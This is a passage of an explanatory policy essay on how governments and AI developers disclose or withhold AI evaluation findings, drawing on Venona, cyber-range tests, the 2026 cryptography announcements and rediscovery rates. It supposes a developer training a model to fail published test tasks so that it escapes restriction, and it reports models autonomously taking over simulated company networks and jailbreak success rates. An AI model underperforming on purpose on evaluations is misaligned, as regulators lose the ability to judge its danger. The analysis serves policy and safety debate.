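The government's case for withholding looks strongest for the twenty-eight messages to companies. Officials say they derived the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Publishing the partner lists would reveal business relationships and might show hackers which organizations had early access to a powerful model. That would justify deleting the names, but it is less clear why it would justify withholding the rest of the text.

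The government's case for withholding the framework is harder to follow. The White House official called it unclassified in August, but in October the government claimed the exemption for classified information. Officials may have classified the document in between, or it may quote a classified threshold. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security. That phrase doesn't exactly match any of the standard classification levels, but it is closest to "exceptionally grave damage", which defines Top Secret. If the framework is that sensitive, the August remark was badly misleading.

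The other two exemptions also fit the framework awkwardly. The 2015 statute mainly protects technical information about threats that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework. Exemption 5 usually protects advice that officials receive before they make a decision, whereas the framework was final. The government might have a stronger case if it claimed that the document records communications with the president.

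FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The letter says that none of the sixty pages contains such a part. NSA conceded this point in 1994 when it gave up its total refusal to release Venona records, and a judge may raise it again about a seven-page document that sets out procedures for private companies.

The government refused the request in full, but its index shows that it was clearing partners for a covered model by 25 June, more than five weeks before it finished the framework. The index lists no record of the terms for joining the software clearinghouse, which Protect Democracy had also requested. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the two sides' September agreement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions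 as of 6 November, and none is known from the weeks since.

### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models and reports much more of what it finds. The institute says its public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on research into more than thirty systems, covering chemistry and biology as well as cyberattacks.

The AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5, shows how the institute usually proceeds. The institute tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has thirty-two steps and would take a human expert an estimated twenty hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged twenty-two steps across all ten. Because the institute gave the number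 of attempts, readers could judge how uncertain the success rate was. A separate paper described the network in more detail.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a more alarming result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

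The institute also disclosed conditions that made the result less impressive. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models more initial access than intended. From these details, a security manager can see that the test is weak evidence of what the models could do on a network where staff are watching for intruders. Without them, a reader might suppose that the models could take over any well-run company.

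The report does not appear to include the models' commands or any working attack code. Readers do not need these to understand the result.

The table compares the two governments part by part. Its middle column shows that the American government publishes a good deal when the model is Chinese.

| Part of the evaluation | US tests under Executive Order 14409 | CAISI's reports on Chinese open-weight models | UK institute's December report |
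|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Not public; officials may share it "as appropriate" | Published | Published |
| Score | Not public; officials may share it "as appropriate" | Published, some with confidence intervals | Published, with the cost |
| Test material | Classified | Described | Described in general terms |
| Harmful output | Not public | Apparently withheld | Apparently withheld |
| Threshold and decision | Threshold classified; no duty to announce decisions | No decision on release, since the models were already available | Refers to OpenAI's published threshold |

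Britain's openness is a limited precedent. The institute does not decide whether a company may release a model, so its scores cannot help outsiders work out a secret threshold for release. It also has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The larger budget could explain why it produces more reports, but it does not explain why American officials told CAISI to stop.

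Once the British institute has announced that a model can take over a hardened network, the US government gains little by withholding the same conclusion about the same model. It could still have reason to withhold its own test material, or results that go beyond what the British tests measured.

### What developers publish themselves

Developers can still publish their own tests, and OpenAI has published the kind of threshold that the US government keeps secret. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level because the model's preliminary test results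 were so strong.

OpenAI has also published results for its safeguards. It reported that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try more than once, so the higher rate does not mean that most of them will fail.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, gives its own figures in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware.

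| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large at every level below the highest. But Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Either the difficulty labels are rough or each group contains too few challenges for small differences to mean much. These results don't change the conclusion that Astra is much more capable, but they make the figure for any single level less reliable. Nobody outside the government can check its classified benchmarks in this way.

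Developers have also sometimes disclosed embarrassing results. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, released their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions.

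This openness is voluntary. Companies choose which tests to describe, and they have an interest in presenting a new model as both powerful and safe. They also withhold some findings. For example, the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI of 5 December 2026 announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms.

A public test by a government body can check such claims. OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which might have been excessive caution or a way to advertise the model. The British institute's December report supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. NSA may have reached the same conclusion months earlier, but if so, the companies that had to defend their networks against such models could not have learned it from a published American report.

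## Which reasons for secrecy apply to AI findings

Most of the reasons for keeping Venona secret have counterparts in AI testing. Evaluators want to protect their tests, as codebreakers wanted to protect their methods. NSA waited for Britain's consent, and a government that tests a company's model may have promised the company confidentiality. Officials worried about people named in telegrams that had been only partly read, while developers worry about scores they only partly understand. NSA also wanted to keep Moscow from learning what American codebreakers could do, and it may now want to hide which weaknesses it can find with AI.

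Such a reason justifies withholding part of an evaluation only if publishing that part would do harm that officials could not prevent by withholding less. Evaluators also have to consider that the finding itself may help an attacker, a danger that hardly arose with Venona.

### Protecting the test

If a government publishes its test questions, people will post copies and solutions online, and developers may train later models on them. Researchers call this contamination, and it can change a score substantially.

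Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a new model has the skill to solve 30 per cent of them. If the model has seen solutions to 40 of the tasks and reproduces them all, its expected score is

40 + (0.30 × 60) = 58 per cent.

A government that restricts every model scoring above 50 per cent would restrict this one by mistake. The evaluators could correct the score if they knew how many solutions were in the model's training data, but even the developer may not know that.

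Publishing the test could also make a model's score too low. A developer that wanted to avoid the restriction could train its model to fail the published tasks without losing its skill at similar ones. This error would be worse, because the government would then clear a dangerous model.

The need to protect methods is a better reason to keep AI tests secret than it was to keep Venona secret, because a published test may be useless for the next model. Disclosing Venona could not have helped Moscow change telegrams it had already sent.

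If a test is secret, outsiders cannot judge it. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the tasks and holding back the rest. If later models did much better on the published tasks than on equally hard unpublished ones, officials could use the gap to detect contamination and roughly estimate its size. They could also publish tests they no longer use and let outside specialists inspect the current ones in confidence. Officials would still choose the sample and the specialists, so the public would have to trust them somewhat, but much less than if the whole test were classified.

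This argument barely applies to scores. A developer who heard that model M, from the invented example of the replica network, succeeded in seven of twenty attempts would learn almost nothing about how the laboratory built the network. Evaluators would need to be careful only with very detailed results, such as a list of the tasks that M failed.

### What developers were promised

American officials can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. A developer that expects the government to publish an embarrassing result may submit its model later, give testers less access, or refuse testing. NSA respected British wishes for a similar reason.

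But officials choose what confidentiality to promise. The UK AI Security Institute publishes detailed results for Anthropic and OpenAI models and still gets to test them. A defender of the American practice could answer that the British institute cannot block a release, so a company risks less by cooperating with it. That may be true, but it would mean that the public learns less about the evidence for more serious decisions.

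The need for confidentiality also fades with time. Before release, rivals may learn from a score how good a coming product is, but afterwards they can test the product themselves. Some developers disclose findings before release. OpenAI publicly rated Astra against its own published threshold before releasing the model broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it also announced that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

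NSA apparently did not ask Britain to agree to the release of Venona until 1994, and British officials then raised few difficulties. Officials who cite a developer's confidentiality should be able to show that they asked the developer for permission to publish.

### Scores that readers may misread

Robert Benson worried that readers would guess at the missing words in the telegram about Eleanor Roosevelt. Readers of AI findings might also guess at the test conditions if a score is published without them. Someone who reads that M broke into a company's network in 35 per cent of attempts may not realise that no human was defending it. A misleading headline could be expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

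A serious argument for withholding scores is that publishing them could discourage developers from joining the voluntary scheme. A developer that submitted its model might get a bad headline, while a rival that stayed out would get none.

Nobody could recover the missing words in the Roosevelt telegram, but evaluators already have the facts readers need to interpret a score. They can publish the number of attempts, the cost, the state of the safeguards and any mistakes in the set-up. They can test competing models on the same tasks and name the developers that declined to take part. If a company's share price then fell, the fall would mostly reflect accurate information, which investors have good reason to want.

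The maker of the file-server software that M broke into has a stronger claim to protection, because it did not submit its product for testing and because naming the product would tell attackers where to look. Evaluators can delete the name, as NSA usually did, but they must eventually disclose it so that customers know to install the repair.

### Hiding what the United States can find or use

NSA reads foreign communications and also protects the US government's most sensitive networks. These jobs conflict when NSA finds a flaw in widely used software. Keeping the flaw secret may let NSA use it against a foreign government, but if the maker repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including that government.

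A software flaw may become useless to NSA within weeks of publication, whereas the agency kept the Soviet telegrams no matter what it published. This reason for secrecy is therefore stronger for some AI findings than it was for Venona. It applies to harmful output and to any test material that shows which foreign systems NSA most wants to enter.

If NSA keeps a software flaw secret to preserve its own access to foreign governments' systems, it also leaves American hospitals and banks exposed, because they use much of the same software. The argument for secrecy is better for flaws that affect only equipment Americans seldom use. Someone has to judge each case, and NSA has an interest in the outcome. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant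 findings from AI-assisted codebreaking. Such a rule could help NSA warn defenders early, but it could also let the agency exploit a weakness before anyone else knew of it.

Secrecy also fails if the adversary has another way to find out, as Moscow did through Weisband and Philby. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the AI companies' work on cryptography. If China did, continued silence would mainly keep defenders and the public uninformed.

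Disclosing that M can break into a company's network would reveal little about NSA. The model belongs to a company, and a foreign intelligence service will assume NSA has tested it.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the many types he distinguished, a "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen or the blueprints of a nuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs to work out the details. Bostrom added that simply showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

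The Venona translations posed little danger of this kind. Nobody could have used the telegram about LIBERAL and his wife to steal a secret. But the spying described in the translations illustrates the difference between an idea and data. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work, while Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow details of how to build one.

Harmful output, such as M's attack code, is a clear data hazard, and evaluators have good reason to share it only with people who can help repair the flaw. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous might have to stay secret permanently, because no software update can remove the danger. Test material poses the same hazard if it includes model answers.

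A conclusion is at most an idea hazard, and its danger depends partly on what attackers already believe. Suppose an attacker is considering spending $10 million to look for a weakness in one of four kinds of encryption. A usable weakness would be worth $200 million to the attacker, and if the chosen kind has one, the search has a 40 per cent chance of finding it.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that the chosen kind is weak | Chance of success | Average return on $10 million |
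|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 5% | 2% | $4 million |
| Exactly one of the four kinds is weak | 25% | 10% | $20 million |
| The weak kind is one of a particular two | 50% | 20% | $40 million |
| Which kind is weak | 100% | 40% | $80 million |

Without any news, the search loses money on average. Learning only that a weakness exists makes the search worthwhile, and each further hint doubles the return. But an attacker who already put the chance of a weakness at 20 per cent would expect a return of $16 million and would start searching without an announcement. The news alone therefore changes an attacker's plans mainly when it surprises them.

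Defenders can use the news too. A bank that learns that one of the four kinds is weak can replace them all, provided a sound substitute exists. Without one, the bank can do little except send less, while the attacker benefits just as much. The case for publishing a conclusion is therefore strongest when capable attackers already suspect it and defenders can act without the details.

Both conditions hold fairly well for cyberattacks on company networks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that leaders had months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered attacks. More than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). After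 these warnings, attackers would mainly learn from a finding about M which model to try, and they would probably try the newest ones anyway. A company could use the same finding to decide how urgently it needs people watching its network at night.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings that were hazardous in this way. They disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

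The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies did not name the weak algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic withheld details only when systems in use were exposed, as the argument from information hazards recommends.

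The public first heard of the later findings on 2 December, when NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. In the same notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the US guidance the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), which is two sentences long and does not mention a discovery.

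Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the news on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether British mathematicians had checked the work. Still, outsiders now had a second government's assurance in addition to the word of NSA and the companies.

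#### How much the announcement gave away

None of these statements named an algorithm, but the advice was a clue. The post-quantum standards replace public-key algorithms, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which let strangers set up a secure connection and sign digital messages. The standards do not replace ciphers such as AES. If moving to the new standards solves the problem, the weakness is presumably in a public-key algorithm.

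Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave a broader hint. Tsai quotes him as writing that he had been briefed, and his advice to readers covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Prince may just have been cautious. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, a summary of press coverage, adds that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken. An attacker could use such hints to choose where to search, though nobody who hasn't been told the secret can tell whether they point to the right place.

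Capable attackers probably already had reason to search for weaknesses. Anthropic's July paper had shown that AI models could help find new attacks, and in September *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. The December news therefore strengthened a suspicion that was already public, and defenders could act on it at once by replacing old algorithms. On this evidence, the companies and the government were right to announce that the weaknesses existed.

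They had less reason to delay the announcement for long. NSA warned in its notice that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a company changes its encryption in 2027, that will not protect messages a foreign service collected in 2026, just as a later change could not protect Soviet telegrams that had already been copied.

#### The missing measure of severity

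The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. A hospital that reads both has to choose between migrating in a hurry and taking four years. The equivalent of a score, such as the computing power an attack would need, would help it decide.

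The case for withholding this score is stronger than the case for withholding M's. A foreign government might learn from a precise figure that it could afford the attack. Whitehouse gave a rough indication instead. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and described the threat as "the domain of national security". That helps a small business but is much less useful to a defence contractor.

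The discovery dates are harder to assess because they might help a rival work out which generation of AI models could find the weaknesses, but they would also show how long users went without a warning. VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Publishing the month of each discovery would let the public judge the delay and would probably give a rival little information it couldn't already guess.

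### Bitcoin and the cost of a vague warning

Bitcoin owners use digital signatures to spend their coins, so a weakness in the signature algorithm could let a thief take the coins. Investors did not know whether the discoveries affected that algorithm. The price fell almost 14 per cent on 3 December, then recovered to about $54,265, still down more than 8 per cent (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). By 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its 4 November level (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026).

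The warning did not cause all of the month's decline, more than half of which came before 3 December. Bitcoin was worth roughly $82,000 on 4 November, given that $41,000 was about half its price that day, and the 3 December figures imply a price of about $59,000 before that day's fall. Investors had other worries, including interest rates and a $6.3 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) mentions. But James Butterfill, an analyst at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to fears about cryptography, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).

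It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the vagueness of the warning. If the weakness affects Bitcoin's signatures, full disclosure might have pushed the price down further, with good reason. If it doesn't, people sold at a loss because of a danger that naming the algorithm would have ruled out. People briefed on the weakness may have known which was true, but ordinary investors had to guess.

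Some of the confusion was avoidable. Anthropic had published research on attacks against lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum encryption, on 30 November, two days before NSA issued its warning. Readers could not tell whether the warning concerned the same work. Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that it did not, and the companies confirmed this on 5 December. Tangermann (2026) noted in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that technology leaders were meanwhile giving vague and sometimes contradictory accounts. NSA could have included the clarification in its notice without obviously helping an attacker.

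### The request to stop looking

Withholding a discovery is different from stopping research that might lead to another, and the US government has reportedly asked for both. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency wanted them to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

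Reuters then reported that Google had also paused, and that Anthropic had been in "a holding pattern" since October. Reuters cited anonymous sources, and NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work was done and "who sees what when".

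Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objects to slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond. But she argues that people can trust an encryption scheme only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

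One clear benefit of a pause is that a spy cannot steal an attack nobody has discovered. A pause may also give defenders time to replace old algorithms before anyone finds more weaknesses in them. How much time depends on what researchers elsewhere are doing. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out the research that Americans could not. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates place Chinese models only ninety days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography, the pause may already have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead.

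The pause also comes at a bad time for testing the replacement algorithms. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still moving to new standards. If those standards have a serious flaw, researchers should find it before most of the internet depends on them.

Anthropic's lattice research shows what such testing can contribute. Goldwasser describes it as a new quantum attack on certain lattice schemes that would need astronomical resources to threaten current systems. The result still gives designers of deployed schemes a better idea of how much safety margin they need.

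A small team working with NSA could continue this testing, but everyone else would depend on the agency to announce any flaws. NSA is also considering a requirement that people in the AI industry hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. A Reuters source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research. The danger of publishing an attack is a good reason to keep it secret for a time, but it does not justify stopping experts from checking the algorithms everyone has been told to adopt.

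### Conclusions, thresholds and decision rules

The table sets out how far each reason extends to the five parts of an evaluation.

| Part | Protecting the test | Developer's confidentiality | Commercial damage | Hiding what the US can use | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | No | At most until release | No, if published with its limits | Rarely | Only if it is surprising or defenders cannot act |
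| Score | Only task-by-task results | At most until release | No, if published with test conditions | Rarely | Sometimes, if it shows that an attack is affordable |
| Test material | Yes, while in use | Only the developer's own secrets | No | Sometimes | If it includes dangerous answers |
| Harmful output | Only if it reveals the tasks | Only the developer's own secrets | Yes, for affected software makers until repair | Sometimes | Yes, at least until repair |
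| Threshold and decision | Weakly | At most until release | No | Exact wording only | Briefly, if an announcement would invite theft |

The main argument for a secret threshold is that developers could aim just below a published one. A developer that knows the government restricts models scoring above 25 per cent may train M to score 24. But developers can learn roughly where the threshold is from the government's rulings on their own models, and this argument gives no reason to hide it from the public, who have no models to adjust. Keeping the tasks secret and changing them often would be a better defence, because a developer could not easily tune its model to a score on tasks it had never seen.

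A very precise threshold might also reveal which kinds of attack American defences cannot stop. Officials could avoid this by publishing a general version, as OpenAI does for its Critical level.

Secrecy about decisions is harder to justify. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is not entirely clear why officials keep this heavier regulation "under wraps". Officials might argue that if they announced they had rejected a model for its dangerous abilities, thieves would know which company to rob. That could justify withholding the model's name, or delaying the announcement while the company improves its security. Officials could still publish how many models they had rejected, on what general grounds and under what rule.

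## How long an AI finding stays secret, and who is exposed meanwhile

Nobody outside the programme could have worked out Venona's results independently, because the work depended on copies of Soviet telegrams that only Moscow and a few other governments held. The secret could escape only through someone who already knew it, as it did through Weisband and Philby. Most AI findings are less protected, because anyone who can use a model can test it, and a company that trains a similar model may discover the same abilities. Even if a government keeps its test report secret, other people can discover the finding without seeing the report.

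An AI finding may stay secret for much less time than Venona did, because others can independently rediscover it. The people who go without the finding in the meantime also have more at stake than the historians who waited for the Venona telegrams.

### Two secrets that outsiders rediscovered

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces had to distribute enormous quantities of key material. James Ellis, of the British agency GCHQ, realised that they could avoid this if the recipient took part in the encryption. In this scheme, now called public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private the matching key that decrypts it. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question came to him in bed one night. He proved that the idea could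 work in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a practical method. American academics later made the same three discoveries without knowing of this work.

| Step | Secret British report | Public paper | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
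| A way for two strangers to agree on a key | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last interval is misleadingly short, because Williamson had thought of the method well before he wrote it up.

Ellis badly misjudged how close the outsiders were. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article from NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis wrote in a classified paper of July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical. They managed it a month later. On 15 October an NSA official concluded in a memo that the technique was no longer secret. GCHQ still waited until 1997 to reveal its part, and for those twenty-one years it was mostly protecting the fact that it had got there first.

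An NSA mathematician warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would erode as others found and spread such ideas. Bomgardner concludes that NSA went on doing its job successfully, often with academics' help. An agency historian might be expected to say so, but it is hard to dispute that the public discovery did a great deal of good, since secure web connections depend on it.

The other secret, a powerful attack on ciphers called differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. IBM's designers knew of it when they created the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the mid-1970s, a cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. In this attack, an analyst encrypts two messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. The cipher mixes the same unknown key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the analyst compares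 them, as it did for Arlington Hall. Some differences then turn up more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs of messages the analyst can work back to the key.

The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, according to Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). After discussions with NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage. The cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in public in 1988. Sean Murphy published the full method in 1990, as did Biham and Shamir in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). Outsiders had published nothing like it for about fourteen years before three sets of researchers did so within about two years.

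The silence did DES users little harm, because IBM had strengthened the cipher against the attack. To use it, an attacker would have had to get the target's machine to encrypt more than a thousand trillion bytes of text the attacker had chosen. But designers elsewhere had no warning, and Den Boer and Murphy used the new ideas against versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. A government can sometimes protect its own people from an attack without telling them about it, but people elsewhere remain exposed.

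### The chance that a secret is still exclusive

Suppose that in any year there is a fixed probability r that someone else finds the secret. It remains exclusive for one year with probability 1 − r, for two years with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and for t years with probability

(1 − r)^t.

The best-known estimate of r concerns software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 flaws for which a private group had written working attack code between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile in a year. At that rate, 41 per cent of secrets would last fifteen years, roughly the time between the end of Venona and the first releases.

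RAND's own data also support a higher figure. Among 127 flaws with a known discovery date and a clear fate, half became public within 5.07 years, which implies about 13 per cent a year if the rate was constant. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, using different data, estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Exclusive after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
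|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's main estimate) | 99% | 94% | 75% | 41% |
| 13% (from RAND's median lifetime) | 97% | 87% | 50% | 12% |
| 20% (Belfer Center's upper estimate) | 95% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| 50% (illustration) | 84% | 50% | 3% | 0.003% |

All these numbers depend on r staying constant, and there is good evidence that it doesn't. A quarter of RAND's 127 flaws became public within about eighteen months, faster than the median implies. Differential cryptanalysis showed the opposite pattern, with a long period without discoveries and then several close together.

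The estimates themselves are also uncertain. The blogger hboeck argues that nobody could derive the 5.7 per cent figure without knowing every flaw that other groups had found. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare article on how the government decides which flaws to disclose, notes that RAND counted flaws that became public, while the main worry is an adversary who finds one and keeps it secret. The table is therefore most useful for showing how much the results depend on r.

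### Flaws found with AI

RAND's data end in 2016, long before people could ask a language model to search for flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. By April 2026 his team was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. The team was also seeing duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same flaw with the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had "never happened before."

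Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, posting as greg k-h (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. According to the project's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, flaws surface among several researchers "often on the same day". Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in May that the project treat any security flaw found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation*, a message on the developers' mailing list, that this would help the team a lot, though he had a reservation.

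These accounts do not give a new value for r, because maintainers see only the flaws that people report, and duplicates attract attention that flaws with a single finder do not. Still, if other people found half of the still-exclusive flaws each month, only one in eight would remain exclusive after three months. RAND's main estimate implies 99 in 100.

Flaws in Linux are also easy to rediscover, because anyone can read its code and many researchers use the same few models. The chance of rediscovery depends heavily on how many people have a comparable tool. When a company finds a flaw with an unreleased model, r may be low until a rival trains a model as good, and may then rise sharply. Even the period before a rival catches up can be short. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography before either had announced any.

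A finding about a model already on sale is the easiest to rediscover. An attacker with an account can give the model a test network and see what it does, though the model's safeguards may interfere.

### What a year of delay means

An AI finding also loses value because the models keep improving. METR tracks this improvement with the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

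If the best model today can complete three-hour tasks half the time, then, on this trend, the best model a year from now will complete thirty-hour tasks half the time. If a result is published one month late, the best model can by then handle tasks about 1.2 times as long as when the result was found. After a three-month delay, the factor is 1.8. Over fifteen years it would be about a quadrillion, which is not believable, but AI capabilities grow too fast for Venona's timetable to be of use for AI results.

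The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. Within that margin, time horizons would grow between eight and thirteen times in a year. The horizons themselves were much less certain.

The practical meaning of a tenfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above thirty minutes, where today's best models are, equal multiples are roughly equal steps in difficulty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that projections based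 on METR's measure do not match what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their own companies. For tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Naam's criticism matters less for cyberattacks than for research. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the result, as it can with a break-in, and are weaker where success takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A tenfold change in a year is therefore a reasonable guide for hacking tasks in a test environment, but probably an overestimate for messier work.

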